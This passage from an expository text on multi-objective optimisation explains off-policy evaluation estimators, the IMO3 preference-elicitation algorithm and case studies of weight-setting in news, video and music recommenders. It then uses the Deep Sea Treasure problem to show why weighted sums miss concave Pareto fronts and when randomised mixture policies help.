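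To test the formula, Feeny and colleagues ran a separate survey in which other respondents valued 73 health states directly. Those values agreed closely with the formula's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical scores. Most utility functions are never tested this rigorously, but the comparison uses population averages, so it gives little evidence of how well the index fits any one patient.

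The formula is the multiplicative form with its zero moved from the worst possible state to death. If utility were measured from the worst state instead, K would be over 100, which makes the attributes very strong complements. Total blindness has b = 0.61, so restoring the sight of a person who is otherwise in perfect health adds 1.371 × 0.39 = 0.53 to their utility. For a person with the other seven attributes at their worst, it adds less than 0.01. The same K applies to every combination of attributes, so sight can't have its own interaction with the others. A multilinear function would allow that, but with eight attributes it would need values for 254 corner states.

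## A news recommender: choosing a policy when the weights are unknown

The Director of Airports answered lottery questions until the analysts could fix every constant. The designer of a news page may find such questions too hard because she hasn't decided how many clicks a more varied page is worth. She also doesn't know how many clicks or how much variety a new policy would bring. Wang and colleagues developed the IMO3 algorithm for this situation. It estimates the results of many policies from old records, shows the designer some of these results one at a time, and asks whether each is acceptable. It then estimates her weights from her answers and uses them to choose a policy.

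Their news problem uses a click log from Yahoo!'s Today Module. The context is a pool of 20 candidate articles, and the action is the article the page shows. They took five pools from the log, with 1,123,158 records in total, so a policy consists of 100 probabilities, 20 for each pool. The two objectives are clicks and diversity. To measure diversity, they describe each article with six numbers and take the distance between the chosen article and the average of its pool. This rewards unusual articles, which is not quite the same as showing a reader many subjects over a week.

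A company would normally compare policies with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new policy and another keeps the current one. Wang and colleagues give two weeks as the typical length of a test. There would be 20⁵ = 3.2 million policies to try even if the page always showed the same article for a given pool, and the designer can't tell beforehand which combinations of clicks and diversity are possible.

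### Estimating a policy that has never run

The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which reuses the records of an earlier policy, the logging policy π₀. Each record contains a context x, an action a, a reward vector r and the propensity π₀(a|x), the probability that π₀ chooses a in context x. If nobody stored the propensities, analysts can estimate them from the log.

In the earlier website example, suppose the logging policy for phone visits (x1) showed article a with probability 0.8 and article b with probability 0.2, and that ten records contain eight visits with a and two with b. The average rewards, with clicks listed first, were (0.8, 0.2) for a and (0.4, 0.6) for b. The plain average of the ten records, (0.72, 0.28), describes the logging policy, but the owners want to know about a policy that shows each article half the time.

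*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) multiplies each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for b, so the estimate is

V̂ = [8 × 0.625 × (0.8, 0.2) + 2 × 2.5 × (0.4, 0.6)] / 10 = (0.6, 0.4).

The general formula for N records includes a cap M on the ratios:

V̂_IPS(π) = (1/N) Σⱼ min{M, π(aⱼ|xⱼ)/π₀(aⱼ|xⱼ)} rⱼ.

Without the cap, the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many logs. An action appears in a share π₀ of the records on average, and weighting those records by π/π₀ changes its share to π. This works only if the logging policy sometimes took each action that the new policy uses. The weakness of IPS is its variance. If the ten records had contained seven visits with a and three with b, the estimate would have been (0.65, 0.54), too high on both objectives. A cap limits the influence of a few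 heavily weighted records, but it introduces a bias that more data will not remove. With M = 2, the original ten records give (0.56, 0.34).

In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) use a different remedy, dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by N. They also calculate an effective sample size, commonly defined as the square of the sum of the ratios, divided by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the ten records have an effective sample size of 6.4 for the half-and-half policy, but only 2 for a policy that always shows b.

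The *direct method* (DM) fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward vector for each context and action, and then averages the predictions under the new policy:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₐ π(a|xⱼ) r̂(xⱼ, a).

It has low variance, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. Suppose an analyst averages each article's rewards over phone and computer visits together, in a log with the same 80:20 split for both articles. The model then predicts (0.68, 0.16) for a and (0.36, 0.72) for b, and the estimate for phone visits is (0.52, 0.44). A longer log would not correct this estimate, because the model ignores the difference between the two kinds of visit.

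The *doubly robust* estimator (DR) starts from the model and uses the records to correct it:

V̂_DR(π) = V̂_DM(π) + (1/N) Σⱼ [π(aⱼ|xⱼ)/π₀(aⱼ|xⱼ)] (rⱼ − r̂(xⱼ, aⱼ)).

In the example, actual rewards differ from the predictions by (0.12, 0.04) for a and (0.04, −0.12) for b. Multiplying these errors by the ratios and averaging gives (0.08, −0.04), which moves the estimate from (0.52, 0.44) to the correct (0.60, 0.40). DR is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is right. It usually varies less than IPS because the ratios multiply only the model's errors rather than the whole reward.

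| Estimator | Eight a, two b | Seven a, three b |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.65, 0.54) |
| IPS with M = 2 | (0.56, 0.34) | (0.59, 0.45) |
| IPS divided by the sum of the ratios | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| DM with the model that ignores context | (0.52, 0.44) | (0.52, 0.44) |
| DR with the same model | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.37) |

The true value is (0.60, 0.40) in both columns, and only the counts differ. A 7:3 split is not unusual, since an 80:20 policy produces it in one out of five sets of ten records.

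The Yahoo! log is a favourable case because the page picked articles uniformly at random, so every propensity is 0.05 and no ratio can exceed 20. Even so, only about 1,000 of the 20,000 records match a policy that shows one fixed article per pool. Wang and colleagues treat the three estimators as identical on this log (strictly, they coincide when every article appears equally often).

Offline evaluation is harder with other logs. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a recommender-style workflow with delayed feedback in which high variance, unreliable error margins and dependence on the choice of estimator together reversed a decision. In simulations, Jeunen and colleagues found that standard 95 per cent intervals contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. Correcting the intervals for the effective sample size cut the data needed to make them reliable by a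 factor of up to 60.

### From accept-or-reject answers to weights

IMO3 assumes that the designer's utility u(v) for a value vector v is a weighted sum with unknown weights θ. Without input from the designer, it first draws L random sets of weights and, for each set, finds the policy with the highest estimated utility. These policies are the candidates for her to judge.

Finding each candidate means solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the policy's probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1 in each context. IPS with a cap adds the constraint π(a|x) ≤ Mπ₀(a|x), because any probability above that level adds nothing to the estimate. If M were 2, no candidate could show b on more than 40 per cent of phone visits. A linear program always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region, so IMO3 can restrict its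 search to policies that are not mixtures of others. The website has three candidates, at least one of which is optimal for any set of positive weights: b everywhere (0.36, 0.72), a on phones only (0.60, 0.48) and a everywhere (0.68, 0.16).

Some candidates make more informative questions than others. To divide the questions between them, IMO3 uses G-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. Let αᵢ be the share of questions about the candidate with value vector vᵢ, and let

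G = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

The quantity vᵢᵀG⁻¹vᵢ then measures how uncertain the utility of candidate i will be after the answers come in. The design uses the shares that minimize the largest of these quantities.

For the three website candidates, half the questions should be about b everywhere and half about a everywhere. The largest uncertainty about any candidate is then 2. No questions about the middle candidate are needed because its value vector is 0.53 times the first plus 0.60 times the last, so its utility can be calculated from theirs. If the questions were split between b everywhere and the middle candidate, the uncertainty about a everywhere would rise to 7.1.

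In each of T rounds, the program draws a candidate according to these shares and shows the designer its estimated value vector. She accepts it with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(v))).

This is the logistic model, a common way to describe choices that are partly random. A policy with a utility of zero has a 50% chance of being accepted.

One answer can give very little information about the designer's weights. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), she would accept (0.60, 0.48) with probability 0.64 and (0.44, 0.40), which is worse on both objectives, with probability 0.61. Multiplying her weights by ten would not change her preferences between policies, but she would then accept either one more than 98 per cent of the time. Her answers are more informative if she judges each policy against a baseline. With weights of (7, 3) and a baseline policy worth (0.50, 0.52), she would accept the first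 policy with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.31. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect an implicit baseline, such as the policy now in use, though their formula has no separate term for one.

After the last question, the program computes the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the weights that make the designer's answers most probable. It then solves the linear program again with θ̂ to get the final policy. The estimate need not be exact, since a range of weights can lead to the same policy, as on the website. Wang and colleagues tried adapting later questions to earlier answers, but this didn't improve the results, so IMO3 fixes the shares before the first question.

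### Simple regret and its two causes

*Simple regret* is the utility of the best policy minus the utility of the final one:

regret = u(V(π*)) − u(V(π̃)),

where π* is the best policy and π̃ the one that the algorithm returns. If the owners' true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the algorithm returns a everywhere, simple regret is 0.564 − 0.524 = 0.040. The policies in the questions don't count, however bad they are, because no reader ever sees them. An agent that learned by experimenting on readers would have to answer for every round, and the usual measure for that is cumulative regret, the total loss over all rounds.

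Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the simple regret of IMO3 with IPS is at most

L exp(−Δ²c²T / 2g) + 2‖θ‖ √(dM² log(2d/δ) / 2N).

The first term covers mistakes about the designer's weights. It falls exponentially with the number of questions T, but extra records do not reduce it. It is larger when the best candidate is only slightly better than the next one (a small gap Δ), when the logistic curve is flat, so that her answers barely depend on utility (a small slope c), or when the questions leave more uncertainty (a large g). The second term covers mistakes about the policies' values, which extra questions do not reduce. In it, d is the number of objectives and δ is a small probability of failure. This term falls with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records.

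The bound is too loose to be much use for predicting actual performance. With two objectives, 500 candidates and 100 questions, the first term is about 105 even with Δ and c at their largest possible values, 1 and 0.25. In the proof, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this part of the regret can never exceed 1. In that best case, it would take about 400 questions to bring the term below 1, and with a gap of 0.1 it would take 40,000. The proof also assumes that the policy with the highest estimated utility is among the candidates. Drawing more candidates makes this more plausible but raises the bound. The practical case for IMO3 therefore depends on its experiments.

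### Four tests with a simulated designer

Wang and colleagues tried the algorithm on four problems.

| Problem | Contexts | Actions | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT1, an artificial benchmark | 5 | 10 | Two mathematical functions |
| Car design | 5 | 10 | Three aspects of crash safety |
| Stock investment | 4 quarters of a year | 48 stocks | Next-day gain and volatility |
| Yahoo! news | 5 article pools | 20 articles | Clicks and diversity |

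The paper compares IMO3 with three other ways of choosing the questions. One shows the designer random policies, and another shows policies that are optimal for random weights. The third, Thompson sampling, draws weights from the current estimate of what she wants, shows the best policy for those weights, and at the end returns the average of all the policies it has shown. The paper also tests IMO3 with the policies' true values in place of estimates. Each result averages 500 runs, five for each combination of ten logs and ten sets of true weights.

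With 20,000 records, 500 candidates and up to 100 questions, IMO3's simple regret was lower than or about the same as that of the alternatives on all four problems. Asking about optimal policies for random weights also worked fairly well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding questions about policies that nobody would want. The gap between estimated and true values stayed roughly constant as the number of questions grew and closed as the log grew, which matches the two terms of the bound. On the three problems other than Yahoo!, DM and DR did at least as well as IPS, and DR was usually slightly ahead.

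Wang and colleagues simulated the designer's answers. For each run, they drew true weights and generated answers from the same logistic formula that IMO3 then fits to them. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights efficiently when its assumptions hold, but not that a real designer would answer this way or that her weights would stay the same for a hundred questions. The simulated designer's utility was also linear by construction, and the Deep Sea Treasure problem shows what a weighted sum can miss. A designer who wanted a minimum level of diversity and cared little about any more would not fit the model.

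These results date from 2022. Researchers have since asked real people similar questions, and several companies have published how changing their weights affected live users.

### Trade-offs learned from real people

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question compared two sets of results for the whole system. In one pair, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donor and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but a smaller share of socio-economically disadvantaged patients would get a transplant. Participants could choose either option or say the two were too close to decide.

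Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses ends with means, since people may know what results they want without knowing which rule would produce them. IMO3 follows the same principle by showing the designer average clicks and diversity rather than individual articles.

They also restrict themselves to linear utilities, because if two people could have any utility functions that never fall when an objective improves, finding the best outcome for the pair would in the worst case take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With a weighted sum, their algorithm can ask up to 30 questions, and each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line (or a plane, with more objectives). If some uncertainty remains, it asks participants to compare samples of possible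 outcomes until the remaining weights are close to one another.

Participants needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers exactly, or 80.0 per cent excluding the cases that participants said were too close to call. When Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted predictions off by no more than 0.1 in utility, agreement rose to 91.2 per cent. Most errors were therefore in close comparisons, where people might well contradict themselves if asked twice.

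They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, to test whether a more flexible method would predict better than a weighted sum, but none did. Among the 13 people who wrote explanations, the weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent of the test answers correctly and the best language model 79.2 per cent. The gap is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that the language models did worse.

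The final step was to average the 26 sets of weights and compute a policy for the average. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, and travel distance the smallest, 0.04. People disagreed considerably. The average weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match, was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. In a simulation with records from 2019, the resulting policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy.

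Most of that improvement did not depend on the questions. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life already reached 92 per cent. The learned weights mainly raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients, from 60.8 to 66.2 per cent for those from disadvantaged communities. The participants were volunteers from academic communities, and the results exclude people who gave up, on average after about eight questions.

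Comparisons like these are now more common than accept-or-reject answers. According to *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), the most common technique is asking people to pick their favourite from several options. People can also set bounds on the objectives. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes a study in which 21 people chose AI-generated magazine covers that traded realism against vivid colour. It compares bounds with pairwise choices and rankings as ways to express preferences. For the designer who wants a minimum level of diversity, a bound would work better than a weight.

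### Weights in live recommenders

When a site can experiment on live traffic, adding a second objective may make the better article harder or easier to identify. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how many observations it takes to identify the best action when the preferences are known. For two actions, the number is proportional to 1/D², where D is the distance from the true difference between their reward vectors to the nearest difference that would change which action is best.

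On phone visits, article a differs from b by (0.4, −0.4). At weights of (0.7, 0.3), D is 0.21, compared with 0.4 if only clicks matter. So it takes about 3.6 times as many observations to find the better article overall as to find the one with more clicks. If a led by 0.4 on both objectives, the weighted comparison would need only 58 per cent as many observations as clicks alone. (These figures assume that the two rewards are equally noisy and that their noise is independent.)

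News organisations have a particular reason not to judge articles by clicks alone. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that they have journalistic aims that may differ from what readers want from a personalised page, and that the licences of some require them to serve a public interest defined in law. At Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper, editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four others. A formula ranks most of the rest. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report what happened when the paper changed its weights:

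| Part of the score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Recency and news value | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Past click rate on the front page | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Predicted interest of this reader | none | 0.20 |

A team of editors, analysts and product managers chose these numbers from experience. The test covered about 58,000 subscribers over 34 days. The share of displayed articles that readers clicked rose by 14.6 per cent, from 0.524 to 0.601, but most of the increase came from readers scrolling past fewer articles. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.17 per cent. Holzleitner and colleagues recount an earlier experiment at Google News that is another reason for caution with click rates. Better recommendations increased clicks on the recommended items by 30 per cent without increasing clicks on the site as a whole.

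Diversity improved too, though only slightly. On a scale where 0 means that all sections of the paper get equal attention, inequality fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for the articles that readers saw and from 0.552 to 0.542 for those they clicked. The number of different articles displayed each day rose from 142 to 245. Nothing in the formula rewards diversity, so this was a side effect of readers having different interests. Aftenposten's weights apply to features of an article, whereas θ in IMO3 applies to the results of a policy. The 20 per cent weight on personal interest therefore doesn't measure how much the editors value clicks relative to diversity. Only one setting was tested, so we can't tell whether another would have served them better.

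In *ACT*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) at YouTube set a minimum for each secondary measure and search for the smallest weights that meet all of them. To predict the effect of a set of weights, they show random pairs of videos to a small share of users, check which video in each pair the formula would have ranked higher, and average the secondary measure over the higher-ranked videos. Across 100 past A/B tests, the predictions for one secondary measure had a correlation of 0.82 with its actual changes. When the engineers deliberately altered the ranking model in a way that harmed this measure, it fell by 13.40 per cent under a weight set by hand and by 2.25 per cent under the recalculated weight. The system recalculates the weights regularly, for example every day, so they follow changes in the model and the audience.

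At Spotify, the weight can change within a single playlist. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, choose tracks one at a time by adding a bonus λ to the relevance score of tracks from a designated group. After k tracks, the bonus is

λₖ = exp(−η × (designated tracks so far − k × R/K)),

where R is the target number of designated tracks, K the length of the playlist and η a setting for how strongly the bonus reacts. Suppose a playlist of ten tracks should contain three designated ones, and η = 1. The bonus starts at 1. It drops to 0.50 if the first track is a designated one and rises to 1.35 if not.

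In a live test with about a million users, this method raised the designated group's share of listening by 5.44 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent for a fixed weight. Total listening time did not fall. Users skipped 0.16 per cent more tracks than they did without any bonus, compared with 0.42 per cent more under the fixed weight. The adaptive method therefore did better than the fixed weight on both measures, although another fixed weight might have done better than the one tested. Moor and colleagues do not disclose what the designated tracks are, so readers cannot judge whether listeners benefit from hearing more of them.

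Jeunen and colleagues, at the social media company ShareChat, set the weights using a long-term goal instead of the designer's judgement. Their short-video recommender adds up weighted predictions of nine kinds of behaviour, such as likes, shares and leaving the app. They treat the list of weights as the action and look for the list that makes users most likely to keep coming back. To collect data, they randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks. Retention was too noisy to use directly, with error margins wide enough to include improvements of up to 300 per cent, so they trained a more sensitive measure to use instead. In a two-week test with 6.4 million users, the learned weights scored higher on this measure than weights engineers had tuned by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. A second test on another platform also found gains in retention and time spent.

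With this approach, nobody has to decide how many likes a share is worth, because both matter only as far as they bring users back. That suits an owner whose real aim is retention. An owner who also values diversity for its own sake would have to add it to the goal and decide how much weight to give it, which is the original problem.

Other companies have automated the search for weights or model settings. On a short-video platform with over 400 million users, *UMRE* (2025) reports 5.5 per cent more likes and 2.7 per cent more follows from a learned way of combining the objectives. At Pinterest, language-model agents now edit the parameters of a recommendation model. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes live tests of the edited models with about 10 million users per group. When the agents searched for edits that improved engagement of all kinds, users opened more images for a closer look and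 made more long clicks, but in some versions they saved fewer images. When the agents searched for edits that increased saves, long clicks fell. The faster search did not remove the conflict between the objectives. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes agents that also write the configuration code and schedule the A/B tests, but a person has to review each test before it starts.

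## The Deep Sea Treasure problem: what a weighted sum misses and what randomising adds

IMO3 and most of the recommenders above rank policies by a weighted sum. Sometimes no set of weights produces the policy the designer wants, even though the agent could easily carry it out. The standard demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which a submarine trades off treasure against time. The computer scientist Peter Vamplew and several co-authors published it in 2011 in a set of test problems for agents with several objectives.

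The submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten cells wide and eleven deep, and moves one cell up, down, left or right on each step. The sea floor gets deeper to the right. Each column has one treasure at the bottom, and treasures farther from the start are worth more. The reward vector has two entries. The first is the value of the treasure, which is 0 on every step until the submarine reaches one. The second is time, which is −1 on every step. A run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure.

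Most ways of steering the submarine are plainly wasteful. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, prove that removing a collision with the sea floor from a run always gives a better run, and that running out of time is always worse than finding a treasure. That leaves the shortest route to each of the ten treasures. The last one is nine columns across and ten rows down, so it takes 19 steps. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the original treasure values and those of a later "convex" version:

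| Steps | Original treasure | Straight line from 1 to 124 | Treasure in the convex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 | 23.7 |

No route dominates another, because a larger treasure always takes longer to reach. A designer could reasonably want any of the ten.

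### Why the weights pick only two treasures

Suppose each step lowers utility by c, so that u = treasure − c × steps. The 50 treasure is worth 49 more than the 1 treasure but takes 13 more steps, so it has higher utility only if c is below 49/13 ≈ 3.8. The 124 treasure is worth 74 more than the 50 treasure and takes only five more steps, so the 50 treasure has higher utility only if c is above 74/5 = 14.8. No value of c meets both conditions. The same calculation rules out the other seven treasures in the middle.

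The submarine therefore goes for 124 whenever c is below 123/18 = 6.83, and for 1 whenever c is above it. At that value the two tie at −5.8, while the 50 treasure scores −45.7. If the weights add up to 1, the switch happens when treasure has a weight of 0.128. A designer who began with equal weights and gradually moved them towards time, hoping for a somewhat shorter trip, would see no change until the weights reached that point, when the trip would drop from 19 steps to one.

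The same result can be seen on a graph of treasure against steps. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope c, and higher lines have larger sums. The maximum is therefore on the highest line that still touches one of the ten points. The eight middle points all lie below the straight line between the two extremes, as the third column of the table shows, so at least one extreme always has a larger sum than any of them. Researchers call such a front concave.

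In the convex version, the points bulge outwards instead. Each extra step adds 3.75 units of treasure between the first two treasures but only 0.65 between the last two, so raising c moves the submarine back through the treasures in turn. The exception is the 20.3 treasure, which, without discounting, lies exactly on the line between its neighbours and can only tie with them. The convex version is now the default in MO-Gymnasium, a widely available software package, according to its *Deep Sea Treasure* page, so a researcher who wants the difficulty described here has to select the concave map.

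In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that learning systems should look for a set of policies that approximates the whole front. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) still find that methods which combine the objectives into one number often approximate the front poorly. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) compares methods on a concave front of ten points. An older method, the Radial Algorithm, which trains each policy separately with its own weights, found only the two extremes. The paper's method, which trains a network on past runs with the desired return as an input, found all ten points.

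Deep Sea Treasure is otherwise a very easy problem. Cassimon and colleagues point out that a table with about 240 entries is enough to learn it, and that nothing in it happens by chance. They propose a harder version with fuel as a third objective and over 350,000 combinations of state and action. Success on the original is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere, but the failure of weighted sums follows from the arithmetic, so no amount of training can remove it.

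### A utility function that picks the 50

A non-linear function can select a treasure in the middle. The Chebyshev function compares a result with an ideal point, here 124 treasure in one step, and scores it by its worst shortfall. Suppose the designer considers 74 units of missing treasure as bad as 13 extra steps. The score is then

u = −max{(124 − treasure)/74, (steps − 1)/13}.

The 50 treasure scores −1, because both shortfalls equal 1. The 74 treasure scores −1.23 because of its 17 steps, and the 24 treasure scores −1.35 because it is 100 short of the ideal. Every other treasure also scores below −1. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny and Weng that, for any point on the Pareto front, this type of function has a set of weights that makes that point the best one.

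So far it hasn't mattered whether the designer maximises the utility of the average outcome or the average utility of the outcomes. A fixed route always brings the same treasure in the same time, so the average outcome is the same as the outcome of any single run. The two criteria can differ once the submarine chooses its route at random.

### Half the runs to each extreme

Suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether the submarine goes for the treasure worth 1 or the one worth 124. The average result is (62.5, −10), which dominates (50, −14). Mixing the two at other odds gives averages that dominate the remaining middle treasures. For example, going for 124 on 40 per cent of runs yields an average of 50 treasure in an average of 8.2 steps, instead of 14. A rule that draws a policy at random and follows it for the whole run is called a *mixture policy*.

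No single run brings 62.5, however. Half of them bring 1 and the other half take 19 steps. With the Chebyshev function, the two criteria therefore disagree about the coin toss:

| Policy | Average result | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every run | (1, −1) | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| 50 on every run | (50, −14) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 124 on every run | (124, −19) | −1.38 | −1.38 |
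| 1 or 124 by coin toss | (62.5, −10) | −0.83 | −1.52 |

A salvage company that sends the submarine out every day and pools the proceeds should use the third column. Fifty runs to the treasure worth 1 and fifty to the treasure worth 124 bring in 6,250 in 1,000 steps, while a hundred runs to the treasure worth 50 bring in 5,000 in 1,400 steps. But the average doesn't help a customer who hires the submarine for a single run with a battery that lasts 15 steps. For this customer, the coin toss leads either to a treasure worth 1 or to a submarine stranded on its way to 124.

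There are other reasons to reject randomising. Roijers and colleagues say that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Kanazawa and Gupta object that unpredictable behaviour makes quality control harder. Their agent randomises while it learns, to help it explore, and afterwards always takes the most probable action.

Taking turns can replace the coin. Roijers and colleagues describe a problem by White in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action returns (10, 10), while alternating between the first two returns (15.8, 14.2). Alternating does better on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. A submarine can't alternate within a run because reaching a treasure ends the run, but the salvage company can send it to the two extremes on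 alternate days.

### The convex hull and the convex coverage set

Roijers and colleagues define two sets of policies for weighted sums. The *convex hull*, a term with a slightly different meaning in geometry, contains every policy that is best for at least one set of weights. A *convex coverage set* is a subset of the hull that contains at least one best policy for every set of weights. The website in the first section had a coverage set of three policies. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that Deep Sea Treasure needs only two. The paper then switches to a modified map on which each of the ten treasures is best for about a tenth of the possible weights.

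If the submarine may randomise, the hull contains infinitely many policies, because every mixture of the two extreme policies ties with them when the penalty for each step equals 6.83 units of treasure. The coverage set still needs only two policies.

Those two are also enough for any utility function that rises with each entry of the average, even if it isn't a weighted sum. Suppose some policy had an average result above the straight line between the extremes. It would then beat both of them for some set of weights. But with fixed weights the agent has a single reward to maximise, and such a problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. That policy would have to be one of the ten routes, and none of them lies above the line. So no policy's average result can lie above the line, and mixtures of the two extremes reach every point on it.

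Roijers and colleagues conclude from this that a designer needs the full Pareto front of unmixed policies only if the utility function isn't a weighted sum and the user also refuses to randomise. Otherwise, a convex coverage set is enough. They had not seen this conclusion stated before. It is a strong argument against computing the Pareto front by habit, but it assumes that the user cares about averages. The customer with the 15-step battery, for example, needs the 50 treasure, which is not in the coverage set.

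When the coverage set has more than two policies, as on the website, the owners should mix only neighbours on the front. Tossing a coin between b everywhere and a everywhere gives (0.52, 0.44), which is worse on both objectives than the middle policy's (0.60, 0.48).

*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Lu and colleagues that the front is convex when policies may randomise (stochastic policies). This is because the set of attainable value vectors is then convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An agent can reach any point on that line by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between the policies for the two endpoints at the start of the run.

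The agent doesn't have to remember which policy it drew. Rodriguez-Soto extends a standard result for single rewards to show that every policy has the same value vector as some *stationary* policy, which chooses actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine can toss the coin in its first cell, where moving down leads straight to the 1 treasure and moving right begins the route to the 124 treasure. It never returns to that cell, so it tosses only once.

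Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in every cell would be a mistake. If the submarine tossed a coin in each cell of the top row to choose between down and right, it would reach the 124 treasure only once in 512 runs and would usually pick up one of the small treasures nearby. It would average about 3 treasure in 2.9 steps, whereas a proper mixture of the two policies averages 14 treasure in the same average time.

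### When mixing is strictly best

Rodriguez-Soto uses an even smaller problem with a single decision. Action a₁ gives a reward of (1, 0) and action a₂ gives (0, 1), so an agent that takes a₁ with probability p has the value vector (p, 1 − p). Suppose the utility function is u = min(x, y), which counts only the worse of the two entries. When it is applied to the average reward, always taking the same action has a utility of 0, while taking each action with probability 0.5 has a utility of 0.5. That is the highest utility possible, and the agent can reach it only by randomising.

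The function min is *concave*, meaning that the utility of the average of any two vectors is at least the average of their utilities. Concave functions therefore tend to favour mixtures, but not always strictly. With u = x + sin(y), which is also concave when y is between 0 and 1, Rodriguez-Soto finds that a₁ alone is best, with a utility of 1 against 0.84 for a₂. With u = max(x, y), which isn't concave, each pure action has a utility of 1 and the even mixture only 0.5. Under a weighted sum, a mixture is never better than both of its parts.

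As the coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) in the first section showed, a strict preference for mixing violates expected utility theory, specifically its independence axiom. The axiom says that if a person finds A and B equally good, they must also find a gamble between A and C as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Let A be (1, 0) for certain and B be (0, 1) for certain. Under min, both are worth 0, so they are equally good. Now let C be A itself, with even odds. The first gamble is then just A, and the second is a coin toss between B and A. The axiom requires these to be equally good, but the utility of the average is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

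There is no conflict if the person cares about the total of many runs, because the axiom then applies to those totals. But if the number of runs is known, a fixed rota is better than tossing a coin. Over ten runs, taking each action five times gives an average of exactly (0.5, 0.5) and a utility of 0.5. Ten coin tosses usually come out uneven, so the expected utility of their average is only 0.38. It rises to 0.46 with a hundred tosses.

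A defender of mixing could point to a parent who has one sweet and two children, and who would rather toss a coin than give it to either child. The usual reply is that this parent values a fair procedure, and should list fairness as an attribute. The toss then has a better outcome than giving the sweet directly, so preferring it is consistent with the axiom. This reply is sound, but it means that a utility function over sweets alone leaves out something the parent cares about.

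### A problem with no best policy

Randomising can also leave an agent with no best policy at all. Rodriguez-Soto keeps the two actions and changes the utility function to

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is greater than 0.

This function always increases when either entry does. It gives y more weight than x, but adds a bonus of 1 whenever x is above 0. For any p above 0, the utility of the average is p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2. Every smaller positive p is therefore better, with p = 0.1 giving 1.95 and p = 0.01 giving 1.995. The utility gets closer to 2 but never reaches it, because at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility is only 1.

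If randomising were forbidden, the agent would have only two policies to compare, and a₁ would have the higher utility, 1.5. A user who judges each run separately would also choose a₁ every time. The difficulty arises only when the utility is applied to the average outcome of a randomised policy. In practice a user would probably be content with p = 0.001, which gives a utility 0.0005 below 2. But an algorithm that keeps lowering p in small steps and then rounds it to 0 would halve the utility in that final step.

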